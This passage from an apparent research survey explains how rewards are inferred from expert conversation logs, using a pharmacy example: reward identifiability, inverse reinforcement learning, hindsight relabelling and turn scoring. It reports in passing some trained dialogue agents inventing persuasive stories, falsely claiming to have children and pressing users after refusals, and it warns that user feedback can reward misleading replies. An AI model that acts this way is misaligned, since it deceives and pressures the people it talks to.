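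This ambiguity doesn't matter to a developer who only wants a policy for the same kind of client, because all three rewards lead to the same policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that ambiguity is a problem only if the rewards that fit the data give different results in the intended use. The ambiguity does matter to anyone who wants to score single turns, because the question about fever could be worth 4 points, −1 or −6, and it would be impossible to tell which from any number of a perfect expert's logs.

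### When the reward can be recovered

An expert who follows the softmax reveals more than a perfect one. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly what remains unknown. Choose any value v(s) for each state. There is then exactly one reward that produces both those values and the observed policy, and with the softmax temperature at one it is

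r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · E[v(s′)]

Counting the unknowns gives the same result. If the expert chooses among three questions in each state, each state has three unknown rewards. The percentages of times the expert asks each question add up to 100, so only two of them are independent. This leaves one number per state undetermined, which corresponds to the state's value.

Behaviour narrows down the reward even less if the reward can depend on the client's reply. Suppose that half of all clients say yes when asked about fever. A reward of zero for either reply has the same average as a reward of 3 for yes and −3 for no, so both lead the pharmacist to make the same choices. In a flu season when 80 per cent say yes, the first reward still averages zero but the second averages 1.8. Skalse and colleagues proved that wherever the probabilities of the replies differ between the old environment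 and the new one, a question's average reward in the new one could be any number. A developer can prevent this by making the reward independent of the reply, but then it can't give extra credit for discovering a fever.

One way to find the missing values is to observe a second expert. Suppose two pharmacists have the same reward, but one cares about the whole consultation and the other only about the present turn. The first asks about fever 3.5 times as often as about cough. If the second asks about both equally often, the two questions have the same immediate reward, and the first pharmacist prefers fever because of what the answer leads to. If the second also prefers fever by the same ratio, the two questions lead to equally good positions.

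Cao and colleagues proved a general version of this. If two experts have the same reward but different discount factors or different clients, their behaviour determines the reward up to a constant, provided their situations differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a test for when they don't. The data cannot distinguish the original reward from a changed one if one potential in the first environment and another in the second produce exactly the same change. Environments that differ only just enough are of little practical use, because small errors in the estimated percentages become large errors in the reward. Two branches of a pharmacy chain might differ enough, but someone would have to know that their staff want the same things.

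Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked when behaviour in a single environment is enough to identify the reward. If each action determines the next state, the behaviour of a softmax expert reveals the return of every trajectory, up to a constant. To divide these returns into rewards for single steps, the trajectories must also be varied enough to give a separate equation for each unknown. In environments where the expert can reach any state from any other, they are varied enough exactly when the lengths of the loops have no common factor greater than one. A single state where the expert can stay put satisfies this condition, because staying put is a loop of length one. Kim and colleagues therefore advise a neuroscientist who studies mice in a maze to let the mouse remain still.

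An expert's questions do not fully determine clients' replies, and Kim and colleagues show that randomness can make different rewards impossible to tell apart from behaviour. If the next state is random and the expert's actions do not affect it, an expert with a 10-point bonus for reaching one particular state behaves exactly like an expert with no bonus.

Cao and colleagues proved that a reward that stays the same from turn to turn can be recovered from a process of limited length only if every state can be reached in the same number of steps. A conversation can't meet this condition if its state is the whole transcript, because the transcript grows with every turn. For example, the pharmacist is in the opening state exactly once, so adding 100 points to every possible first question would not change anything she does.

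Reducing the state to a list of known facts can make the reward recoverable up to a constant, provided that the number of turns and the reward for the final state are known and the questions lead to varied enough results. This works because a wasted question leaves the list unchanged, so the expert can reach any list in the same number of turns by wasting some of them at the start. The method assumes that the expert cares only about which facts they have, not how they got them.

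If a language model answers a single prompt and the whole answer counts as one action, there is no next state, so potential shaping can't arise, but many rewards may still fit the data. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) infer a reward from pairs of answers, one from a model trained to avoid toxic language and one from its original version. Each pair adds the constraint that the first answer should score higher. Their method finds pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally, and requires a larger gap between their scores. They prove that these extra constraints shrink the set of possible rewards, but a smaller set is an improvement only if it still contains the true reward. Patel and colleagues could check this because they knew the reward used to train the model, but nobody knows a pharmacist's true reward.

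### Separating aims from biases

All these results depend on knowing the rule that turns the expert's reward into her choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this rule the planner. It includes everything about how well or badly she pursues her aims, such as forgetfulness, false beliefs and a habit of looking only one step ahead. The logs show the policy that results from the reward and the planner together. If the planner is unknown, any reward can fit that policy, because some planner will turn that reward into the observed behaviour.

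Suppose a pharmacist always asks about fever first. The sensible explanation is that she wants useful information and is fairly good at getting it. She might instead want nothing and follow a planner that produces the same habits whatever the reward. Or her reward might be one point for whatever she does, and she always chooses the action with the highest immediate reward. This is behaviour cloning written as a reward function. The most troubling explanation is that she wants her clients to remain uninformed but always chooses the action that serves this aim worst.

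More logs can't rule any of these out, because they all predict the same behaviour in every state. Varied environments may not help either, since an unrestricted planner can produce any behaviour in any of them. Choosing the wrong reward could lead to large regret, which is the difference between the best return possible and the return a policy earns. For any policy a machine might adopt, there is a reward under which the policy's regret is at least half of the largest regret possible for any policy under any reward.

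Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out a pharmacist who wants ignorant clients and fails every time, even though that theory sounds absurdly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the complexity of an explanation as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, reversing both the aim and the planner adds only two minus signs to the program. The two empty explanations, in which she wants nothing or wants whatever she does, are close to the shortest possible, because any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce her policy and these contain little else.

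A sensible explanation of a person's behaviour has to describe their biases as well as their aims. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes what people will pay for something. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full explanation would have to specify by how much.

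Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the empty and reversed explanations are simple, given a programming language in which operations such as negation are short. They only conjecture that every sensible explanation is much longer than the empty ones, and their evidence for this is mostly qualitative, such as the fact that judgements about what is rational vary between cultures and within the same person. But the reversed explanation is enough to show that simplicity is not a reliable guide, and it doesn't depend on the conjecture. A machine that adopted the reversed aim and pursued it competently would do the opposite of what the pharmacist wanted.

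### When the model of the expert is slightly wrong

Researchers usually assume that the expert is optimal or follows a softmax, and hope that this is close enough. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines how far the real expert can depart from the assumed model before the inferred reward becomes wrong. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarises the result for one version of the softmax model, which leads to the right optimal policies only if the real expert takes the optimal action more often than any other. Suppose it is better to ask about cough first, but seven pharmacists in ten ask about fever first because a checklist puts it first. The inferred reward will then wrongly favour asking about fever.

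Skalse and Abate's first study only distinguished right rewards from wrong ones. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they measured the size of the error. Ordinary numerical distance is a poor measure because two rewards can be numerically close and still rank all policies in opposite orders. They used a distance that first removes differences due to scale and shaping, and is zero only when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. They found that very mild errors in the model of the expert can lead to very large errors in the reward.

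Under the softmax formula, a small change in how often experts ask a rare question can greatly change its inferred value. Suppose that pharmacists ask about fever 70 per cent of the time and about allergies 1 per cent of the time. The inferred difference in value is ln 70, or 4.25. If they instead ask about allergies 0.1 per cent of the time, it is ln 700, or 6.55. A change of less than one percentage point moves the estimate by 2.30, which is more than the difference between fever and cough when experts choose them 70 and 20 per cent of the time. Logs also contain the least data on rare questions, and habit or a badly designed form could easily explain why they are rare.

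### Why did she stop after three questions?

A pharmacist asks three questions and then recommends a medicine without asking about allergies. She may have had enough information, she may have been short of time because other clients were waiting, or the client may have been impatient and about to leave. The table shows made-up numbers for each explanation, with the usual penalty of one point per question.

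| Reading | Worth of the answer | Cost of asking | Net for the pharmacist | Net for a machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Time was short | 3 | 1, plus 4 for the clients waiting | −2 | 2 |
| Client was impatient | 3 | 1, plus 4 for the risk of losing the client | −2 | −2 with this client, 2 with a patient one |

The pharmacist stops in all three cases. A machine that never gets tired and can talk to many clients at once should also stop if she stopped because she had enough information. If she was short of time, it should ask about allergies. If the client was impatient, it should ask only patient clients. A cloned model stops where the pharmacists stopped, whatever their reason.

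Inverse reinforcement learning can easily infer the wrong reason why the expert stopped. If its features are the number of symptoms learned and the number of questions repeated, the natural way to explain her stopping is to give further facts little weight. The queue is not in the transcript, so the algorithm assumes that she was free to continue. This is an error about which options she had. Skalse and Abate cite work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues which found that such errors can sometimes be catastrophic. The client's impatience is easier to deal with, because a good model of when clients leave would account for it. The expert may also have been overconfident and wrongly believed that three answers were enough. The fourth answer could then be worth 3 points to her by her own standards, although she behaved as if it were worth 0.5.

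A pharmacy could compare busy and quiet hours. If a pharmacist skips the allergy question during the day but asks it at night, when nobody is waiting, she probably skips it for lack of time. The comparison uses varied environments, as Cao and colleagues recommend, and it is valid only if she has the same aims on both shifts.

A colleague who watched the conversation would probably guess the reason correctly without any such comparison. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to people as well as machines, so they conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how they go wrong. They call these normative assumptions. In a pharmacy, one might be that pharmacists don't want to harm their clients, which rules out the reversed aim. Developers can build such assumptions into an algorithm, and that may be enough in practice. The theorem still holds, because the assumptions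 come from outside the logs.

An expert's mistakes can reveal more about their aims if we know what form the mistakes take. The 70/20/10 split showed how much better one question was than another only because the experts sometimes chose the worse one. Skalse and colleagues found the same effect when people compare pieces of behaviour, down to single steps. If the raters' errors follow a softmax, unlimited comparisons determine the reward for everything that can happen. Raters who make no errors reveal only an order, so at least the scale of the reward remains unknown. Similarly, if we know that pharmacy staff drop questions when the queue is long, the questions they keep asking are probably the ones they value most. This helps only if the mistakes are described correctly, and even small errors in that description can distort the inferred reward.

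Schwarzer and colleagues replace the description with examples by training a neural network on behaviour for which the reward is already known. One part of the network turns several recorded trajectories into a summary of the task, and another uses that summary to predict the reward in any state. The demonstrations can be very poor, as long as they contain some evidence of the aim. On a set of robotics tasks, the method inferred rewards from arbitrarily bad demonstrations about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed. Under standard assumptions, it makes the best possible use of the evidence when given unlimited data.

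The main condition for supervised reward inference is that people behave the same way, mistakes included, in the training data and in the logs it is later applied to. A pharmacy might produce training data through role play, telling some pharmacists to be thorough and others to clear the queue. The network could then learn to recognise hurry in real conversations, if pharmacists hurry at work the way they do when acting. The method is a promising way to handle unknown biases, but collecting new data like this gives up much of the appeal of using only existing records.

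### What a recorded outcome adds

Suppose the pharmacy also records that the client bought the medicine. The purchase doesn't rule out any reward unless we assume something about what the pharmacist was trying to achieve. If she only wanted to make a safe recommendation, the sale was a side effect, and every reward that fitted her questions still fits them.

If she was pursuing the sale and the designer's points describe her aim exactly, the return of this conversation is known to be 17. Skalse and colleagues analysed an ideal version of this case, in which a learner sees the exact return of every possible trajectory. Knowing these returns determines the scale of the reward and rules out both the pharmacist who wants nothing and the one who wants ignorant clients. It does not rule out potential shaping with a potential of zero at the start. Each of the three rewards in the shaping table adds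 up to 17, so all three remain possible. Even perfect knowledge of the returns would not show whether the question about fever earned 4 points or lost 6.

In this ideal case, the pharmacist's choices add no information about the reward, because shaping leaves them unchanged too. In practice, her choices may still be useful, since logs record outcomes only for the conversations that took place.

A more cautious assumption is that the sale was one of her aims. The sale then becomes another feature with an unknown weight, alongside the number of symptoms learned. If she regularly asks about allergies even though the question loses sales, the weight on sales must be low compared with the weight on information. This conclusion again depends on a model of how she chooses, because a pharmacist who wanted sales but didn't realise that the question put clients off would ask it too.

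A recorded sale is consistent with all three readings of the pharmacist who stopped after three questions. If the client came back the next day with an allergic reaction, we would learn that three questions had not been enough, but not whether the pharmacist had thought they were.

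## Hindsight relabelling: reading a goal or a better reply from what happened later

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from the pharmacist's choices without using their outcomes. Hindsight relabelling starts from those outcomes and can use them to supply a new goal, a new action or a score.

Suppose the feverish client answers all three questions, then mentions that aspirin gives him a rash and leaves without buying anything. The table shows what each operation could do with this log.

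| What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Every word of the conversation | Count it as a successful attempt to learn his symptoms, not as a failed sale |
| Action | The goal and everything said before that turn | Replace the question about a cough with one about allergies |
| Score | The goal and every word | Give the fever question a high score because the answer narrowed the choice of medicine |

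Only scoring directly produces a reward for a turn. Changing the goal or the utterance produces new training examples that a model can learn from through cloning or reinforcement learning.

### A failed attempt at one goal is a success at another

The best-known form of goal relabelling comes from *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). Its example is a hockey player who shoots and misses the net on the right. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm learns little from this except that the shot failed. But the shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so it is a good example of how to hit that spot.

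The algorithm trains a policy that takes a goal as input along with the state. After each attempt, it stores every step with the original goal and the reward earned. It then stores the same steps again with a goal that the attempt did reach and recalculates the rewards to match, so even an attempt that earned only penalties provides an example of success.

Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested relabelling on a row of bits. The agent flips one bit per turn and loses a point each turn until the row matches a target. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, so an untrained agent practically never reaches the target and every reward it gets is −1. Deep Q-learning, a standard algorithm, solved the task for rows of up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 bits with it. Relabelling also let a simulated robot arm learn to push, slide and pick up objects from a reward that recorded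 only success or failure.

The technique is still in use. *GCHR* (2025) describes a version in which a step's new goal can be any state the agent reached at or after that step. In the pharmacist's log, the question about fever could then serve as an example of how to learn a client's temperature, find out what kind of cough he has, or arrive at a recommendation.

Relabelling requires a rule for telling which goals a state satisfies. Such a rule is easy to write when the goal is a box's position on a table and harder when the goal is a reassured client. Relabelling also requires that the goal affect only what the agent does, not how the world responds to those actions. A puck hit the same way slides the same way wherever the player was aiming. Similarly, a client responds to the pharmacist's words, not her private aim, so the condition seems reasonable as long as the relabelled goal is hers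 alone. The condition fails when the goal is something the client knows about or wants.

### Inferring which goal a conversation served

Using the final state as the goal works if the aim was to reach some state, but not if the aim was to trade one thing against another, such as learning a lot while asking little. *Rewriting History with Inverse RL* (Eysenbach, Geng et al., 2020) extended relabelling to any set of reward functions. Its method assumes the agent was pursuing one of several known goals and infers from the trajectory which one it was probably pursuing.

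The maximum-entropy formula supplies the answer. Each goal g has its own reward, and therefore its own return R_g(τ) for a conversation τ and its own constant Z(g). Bayes' rule turns the formula round:

P(g | τ) ∝ P(g) · exp(R_g(τ) − log Z(g))

Here P(g) is the prior probability of goal g. Z(g) sums exp(R_g) over conversations as before, but weights each conversation by the probability of the client's replies. The probabilities of the client's replies in the recorded conversation are the same under every goal, so they cancel.

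This is the posterior distribution of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, and Eysenbach and colleagues proved that it is also the best way to relabel. In the ideal dataset, each goal would appear with its proper frequency, and its conversations would follow the maximum-entropy formula. When only the goals can be changed, relabelling with the posterior minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data and this ideal. Relabelling therefore never moves the data further from the ideal, because keeping the original goals was one of the options.

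Hindsight Experience Replay is a special case in which the reward is zero if the trajectory ends in the goal state and minus infinity otherwise. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so every goal except the one reached has probability zero.

The term log Z(g) corrects for some goals being easier than others. Suppose conversation 1 earns 10 points under goal A and 1 under goal B, while conversation 2 earns 8 and 3. Choosing the goal with the higher return assigns both conversations to A, although conversation 2 is the better example of how to pursue B. Averaging exp(R) over the two conversations gives a rough estimate of Z, so log Z is about 9.43 for A and 2.43 for B.

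| | Return under A | Return under B | A, less log Z | B, less log Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.57 | −1.43 |
| Conversation 2 | 8 | 3 | −1.43 | 0.57 |

The correction moves conversation 2 to goal B. If the two goals are equally common, it raises the probability that the conversation served B from 0.7 to 88 per cent.

Eysenbach and colleagues showed the same effect with a simulated running robot with many possible target speeds. They added a constant to the reward for one speed. Without log Z, the algorithm attached that speed to far too many runs, and a policy cloned from the relabelled runs performed badly. The constant made no difference when the algorithm included log Z.

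Li, Pinto and Abbeel (2020) noticed the same bias in *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning* and solved it by ranking. They give each trajectory the goal for which it ranks highest among recent trajectories. Conversation 1 ranks first under A and conversation 2 ranks first under B, so the result in this example is the same, however the returns are scaled.

A real estimate of Z needs many more than two conversations, and expert logs are a poor sample for it because they contain only what experts tend to do. If nearly all the pharmacists were pursuing A, few logs would score well under B, so the estimate of Z for B would be too low and too many conversations would look like attempts at B.

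One experiment resembles working from logs alone. Eysenbach and colleagues took about a thousand demonstrations for each of three simulated robot tasks, deleted the goal of each one, inferred it with the formula, and trained a policy to imitate the demonstrations given the inferred goals. The policy earned much more reward than one cloned from the same demonstrations without goals, which did no better than chance. Pharmacy logs rarely state whether the pharmacist was trying to diagnose, reassure or sell, so the method could help sort them by goal.

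However, the method only chooses among reward functions that someone has already written down. If nobody lists safety as a candidate, the formula will attribute a cautious pharmacist's questions to whichever listed goal fits them best, even if the fit is poor. The formula also assumes that experts choose by the softmax, so an expert's biases lead to wrong inferences, as they do in other forms of inverse reinforcement learning.

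### Changing the task behind a dialogue

*Context-Aware Language Modeling for Goal-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (Snell, Yang and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to AirDialogue, a collection of 402,038 conversations about airline bookings. In the booking task, the customer has 12 requirements and the agent has a table of 30 flights. The agent succeeds by booking a flight that meets all the requirements or by correctly saying that none does.

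If an agent tells the customer that no flight is suitable when the table contains one, the dialogue is a failure. The same dialogue becomes a correct example if a table without a suitable flight replaces the original. Successful dialogues are useful too, because the same booking would have been correct with a vast number of other tables. The team drew tables at random until they found one under which the dialogue earned full marks, then trained a small language model on the results.

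The model completed 88 per cent of tasks with a simulated customer, the same rate as reported for people. Without relabelling, it completed 66 per cent. A preliminary stage of training on flight tables also mattered, and leaving it out reduced success to 39 per cent. An ordinary language model of the same size, trained only on the successful dialogues, completed 38 per cent.

The swap is legitimate because the customer never sees the flight table, so a different table would not have changed anything the customer said. Changing the flight the customer wanted would produce nonsense, because the customer would ask for one thing and need another. In a subtler example from Snell and colleagues, an agent bargains for a valuable item and ends up with a cheap one. Relabelling the dialogue as though the agent had wanted the cheap item makes it look like skilful bargaining, though the other party chose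 to give that item away. A model trained on such examples would be too optimistic about how people respond.

A pharmacy could therefore swap the list of medicines in stock, but not the client's symptoms. It would also need a way to check whether a recommendation was right for the new list. This check is simple for flights but much harder for medicines. In counselling, even less can be swapped, because the client's own problem defines most of the counsellor's task.

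### Writing a better reply after the fact

Goal relabelling keeps the expert's words, so it can't add a good question that nobody asked. Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, change the words instead. They start from the observation that it is easier to tell what someone should have said after reading the other person's reaction. Their method needs a set of dialogues and a reward for each whole dialogue.

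The language model GPT-3.5 reads a finished dialogue, picks out three utterances the expert could have improved, and suggests a replacement for each. In one counselling dialogue, a teenager complained of pressure from their parents, and the supporter answered that the parents surely wanted what was best. GPT-3.5 flagged this as possibly dismissive and suggested acknowledging the pressure and asking how it felt. The method then chooses one of the three replacements at random and discards everything after the original utterance.

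A second model, called the forward model, writes a new ending to the dialogue, including both speakers' lines. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned it on the original dialogues because ordinary language models wrote speakers who were too agreeable and formal. They trained another version on the quarter of dialogues with the lowest rewards and used it occasionally so that some of the imagined clients would be difficult. A language model then scores the new dialogue on the same scale as the originals, with several of the original dialogues and their rewards in its prompt as examples.

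These regenerated dialogues make the dataset five times as large. An offline form of Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method, then trains a seven-billion-parameter model on it.

The researchers tested the method on two collections of conversations between people. One contains 1,053 counselling dialogues in which the person seeking help rated the strength of their negative emotion from 1 to 5 before and after the conversation. The other contains 1,017 dialogues in which one person tried to persuade another to donate up to $2 to the charity Save the Children. For each task, 15 people talked to each of the trained agents three times. The researchers also ran 400 donation conversations between each agent and simulated users.

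| Training | Donation by people | Donation by simulated users | Fall in negative emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning the best quarter of the original dialogues | $0.31 | $0.42 | 1.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on dialogues invented from scratch | $0.52 | $0.64 | 1.1 |
| Cloning the best quarter of the enlarged set | $0.35 | $0.51 | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on the enlarged set | $0.57 | $0.85 | 1.7 |

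The full method has the highest average in every column, but the evidence from real donations is weak. It leads the nearest alternative by 5 cents, while donations had a standard deviation of 75 cents. With 45 conversations per agent, the standard error of that difference is about 15 cents. An untrained GPT-3.5 with a carefully designed prompt raised $0.51.

The clear gain in donations came from simulated users. Hong and colleagues attribute it to the larger share of unfriendly users in the simulation, whom their agent handles better. Another possible explanation is that the agent learned what persuades GPT-3.5, which played the simulated users and had also suggested the improved utterances.

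The counselling results are more convincing. Negative emotion dropped by 0.6 points more with the full method than with cloning, a difference of about four standard errors if the conversations are treated as independent. People rated the full method's agent 4.2 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 3.1 for the clone. In the sample dialogues, the clone mostly sympathised, while the other agent suggested things to try. But the participants picked a problem from the original dataset to talk about, so some of them may have been acting.

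The client never heard the regenerated utterance, so the forward model's guess replaces the recorded response, and the reward for the new dialogue depends on that guess. The utterances can also contain made-up claims. One of GPT-3.5's suggestions for the charity worker added a story, absent from the original message, about a boy in Syria who could go to school again thanks to donors. In one of the sample dialogues, the trained agent told a user that it had children. Claims like these may well raise donations, and the reward does not penalise them, but they could be dangerous in a pharmacy.

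A suggestion may also rely on information that the expert didn't have yet. The client with the fever mentioned aspirin only at the end. A model that has read the whole log might suggest asking about aspirin at the start, which the pharmacist had no particular reason to do. A fair suggestion would have been to ask about allergies in general.

### Scoring a reply by the user's next message

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (March 2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, leave the reply as it was and score each of its tokens. They take the conversation so far, x, the reply, y, and the user's next message, o. The model calculates the probability of each token in the reply twice, once from the conversation so far and once with the next message added to the prompt as a hint. The score of token i is the difference between the logarithms:

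Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) − log π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)

Suppose a reply recommends ibuprofen, and the client answers that he has already said he is allergic to it. If the probability of the word "ibuprofen" falls from 0.40 to 0.02 once the model is given the client's answer, the word's score is ln(0.02/0.40), or about −3.0. Training then makes the word less likely in similar conversations. In one of the paper's examples, a user receives a draft email and asks for a more formal version. Words such as "Hey" and "Quick" in the draft then get large negative scores. If the next message is about something else, the scores are close to zero.

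The method needs no labels or separate reward model, and it can score existing logs without generating anything. Kleine Buening and colleagues used 14,000 conversations between real users and two older assistants, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, chosen because they contained some feedback. These yielded about 50,000 scored replies. Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, improved on all five main tests by 0.8 to 2.6 points. The smaller Qwen3-4B rose from 37.9 to 46.1 on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on difficult mathematics and programming questions.

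Cloning the same replies reduced the smaller model's AlpacaEval score to 18.9. The improvement therefore came from the users' reactions, not the quality of the assistants' replies. Filtering also helped. On a random sample of conversations, the larger model gained only 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and lost 0.6 on the difficult questions.

These logs come from assistants, not experts. Users expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations, which gave the method plenty of mistakes to correct. A pharmacist makes fewer mistakes, and her clients mostly answer questions without commenting on them. If she asks for a temperature and the client replies "38.5", the reply is neither praise nor a complaint. It could even lower the question's score, because a model that already has the temperature in its prompt is less likely to ask for it. Learn-to-Ask avoids this problem by rewarding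 a question for the information it brings out.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, under idealised assumptions about users and the model, the score of a whole reply equals the user's hidden reward for it, minus a normalising term. In expert conversations the user is the client, so this reward is the client's rather than the expert's. A client who wants antibiotics for a cold may be delighted with a pharmacist who hands them over. They warn that users' reactions can encourage unsafe or misleading replies, and that the method cannot distinguish this from legitimate feedback.

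In *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (June 2026), Liu, Zhang and colleagues found that giving the model more information about the future than the user's next message can make the results worse. They trained a four-billion-parameter model to serve simulated customers of an online shop, using a second copy of the model with extra information to score each turn. The untrained model completed 27.2 per cent of the test tasks. Training raised this to 30.4 per cent when the scoring copy was given the immediate response to each action, but lowered it to 22.5 per cent when the copy was given a complete successful example of the same task. Liu and colleagues explain that the copy gave high scores to actions that matched the example, even when they made no sense at that point in the agent's own conversation.

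In their own method, a model reads the whole finished attempt and writes a short comment on each turn. The scoring copy receives the comment for the turn being scored and the final result, but none of the later actions. The method raised success to 34.9 per cent.

The comments can include a corrected action, which allowed a direct comparison between scoring and rewriting. Training the model to imitate the corrections gave 29.1 per cent, 5.8 points less than using the same comments to score the original actions. One of the researchers checked 75 comments by hand and judged about a third of them wrong or useless. Some depended on information that only came out later, as in the aspirin example. Imitation trains the model to copy bad corrections, whereas scoring limits the damage to one turn's scores.

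*Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) trains the model to predict how the environment will respond to each action, as well as to learn from hindsight scores. On the same shop benchmark, hindsight scoring alone raised success from 27.2 to 29.4 per cent, and the combination raised it to 38.7 per cent. Learning to predict responses without the scores lowered it to 20.1 per cent. Expert logs include the client's reply to every question, so they could support the same training task. However, both studies trained on new attempts by the agent, not stored conversations.

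### When a success is partly luck

After relabelling, the simplest approach is to clone the conversations that turned out well. The main objection is that the most common way to succeed is not necessarily the best. Suppose sales staff use a pushy opening in 90 per cent of conversations and make a sale in 30 per cent of those. In the rest they use a careful opening and make a sale 60 per cent of the time.

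| Opening | Share of all conversations | Success rate | Successes per 100 conversations | Share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushy | 90% | 30% | 27 | 82% |
| Careful | 10% | 60% | 6 | 18% |

A model that imitates only the successful conversations uses the pushy opening 82 per cent of the time, although the careful one works twice as well. It would make a sale in about 35 per cent of conversations, compared with 33 per cent for a model that clones all the logs and 60 per cent for one that always uses the careful opening.

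Bayes' rule shows why. For an action a in state s,

P(a | s, success) = π(a | s) · P(success | s, a) / P(success | s)

*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the general form of this equation for any target return. Imitating successes multiplies how often the experts choose each action by a factor that depends on how well the action works, so their habits still affect the result. More logs only make the estimate of 82 per cent more precise. Repeating the process on new conversations would eventually help, because each round doubles the odds of the careful opening. Its share would rise to 18, 31, 47 and then 64 per cent, so this better opening would become the more common one only after four rounds of talking to real clients.

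Copying successes is risky when chance affects the outcome. If a client's response to an opening were completely predictable, one success would prove that the opening worked on that kind of client, and copying it would be safe. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates the danger with a gambling game. One action always scores 1 point, the other two are gambles, and the data contains all three equally often. Among the games that scored exactly 1 point, two thirds used the safe action and one third used a gamble that loses 2.5 points on average. A model that imitates those games scores an average of −0.17, while the safe action would score 1 every time.

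They prove that imitation can reach an outcome reliably only if knowing that the outcome occurred reveals nothing more about how the environment responded to the actions. A sale doesn't meet this condition, because knowing that a client bought something makes it more likely that the client was receptive. The successful logs therefore make clients look easier to persuade than they are. Hong and colleagues saw signs of this in their donation experiment, where agents trained to imitate the most successful dialogues either pressed too hard after a refusal or failed to change their approach.

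Other theoretical work supports this. In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022), Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that imitation conditioned on high returns leads to the best policy only under stronger assumptions than those needed by methods that estimate the value of each action. One of these assumptions is that the environment is nearly predictable. In *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (2022), Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues proved that imitating relabelled experience does not necessarily improve a policy, although a simple modification guarantees improvement under some assumptions.

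One way to remove the effect of habit is to divide each opening's share of successes by its share of all conversations. The pushy opening makes up 82 per cent of successes and 90 per cent of all conversations, a ratio of 0.91. The careful opening has twice the success rate, and its ratio is also twice as high, at 1.82. The logarithms of these ratios are −0.10 and 0.60. The token score of Kleine Buening and colleagues has the same form, but uses the user's next message in place of the sale. It compares a token's probability given that message with its probability without it. Scoring can therefore favour a rare but effective reply where imitation would not. However, ratios for rare replies are unreliable. If the careful opening appeared in only ten logs, its success rate would have a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

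Paster and colleagues propose a different fix, called ESPER, which replaces each trajectory's recorded return with the average return of its cluster. A neural network sorts the trajectories into clusters, and its training encourages clusters that help to predict what the agent did but not how the environment responded. Each cluster then contains similar behaviour with a fair mixture of good and bad luck. ESPER then trains a policy to produce actions for a requested average. In the sales logs, the clusters would ideally match the two openings, with averages of 0.3 and 0.6, and a request for 0.6 would produce the careful opening.

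ESPER outscored imitation conditioned on the recorded return in three games, each with a best possible score of 1. It scored 1.00 versus −0.02 on the gambling game, 0.99 versus 0.80 on Connect Four with an opponent that sometimes moves at random, and 0.81 versus 0.57 on the number puzzle 2048.

ESPER averages out luck that is unrelated to the expert's choice, but in conversations some luck is related to it. If staff save the careful opening for clients who already seem ready to buy, the opening's 60 per cent success rate is partly due to those clients, and neither the average nor the ratio corrects for that.

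## Scoring each turn by what the expert went on to find out

A sale comes at the end of a conversation and depends on much besides the expert's words. The facts a client supplies along the way are easier to trace to particular turns. If the pharmacist asks about a cough and hears that it is dry, her question brought out that fact, whether or not the client later buys anything. Learn-to-Ask, a method that Wei and colleagues published in October 2025, uses such facts to score every turn of a recorded conversation without simulating a client. A later version appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

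### A consultation as a list of facts to cover

Wei and colleagues picture a consultation as a graph of facts, which the pharmacist can visit in any order until she has enough to choose a medicine. Learn-to-Ask scores each turn against the facts she still had to visit, so a model's question can earn full credit even if she didn't ask it until later.

In theory, the best next question is the one with the highest expected information gain, meaning the one expected to most reduce the pharmacist's uncertainty about the client's condition. Calculating this would require a probability for every possible condition and every possible reply, which nobody has for an open-ended conversation. Wei and colleagues instead assume that experts have learned from years of practice to ask roughly the questions with the highest expected information gain.

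Following the experts also has an advantage over the calculation, because their questions reflect what is at stake as well as what is uncertain. A yes-or-no question that splits clients evenly yields one bit of information, while one that 98 per cent answer with no yields only about 0.14 bits. Pharmacists ask about drug allergies, even though the question is nearly pointless by this measure, because missing the rare client with an allergy can be dangerous.

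### From the log to a reward

The algorithm first keeps only the conversations that succeeded. It then splits each one at every turn into the conversation so far and the observed future. A language model, the extractor, reads both parts and lists the important new facts the pharmacist obtained in the observed future. This list is the target for the turn, and if it is empty, the target is to stop. The pharmacist's log from the first section produces four targets.

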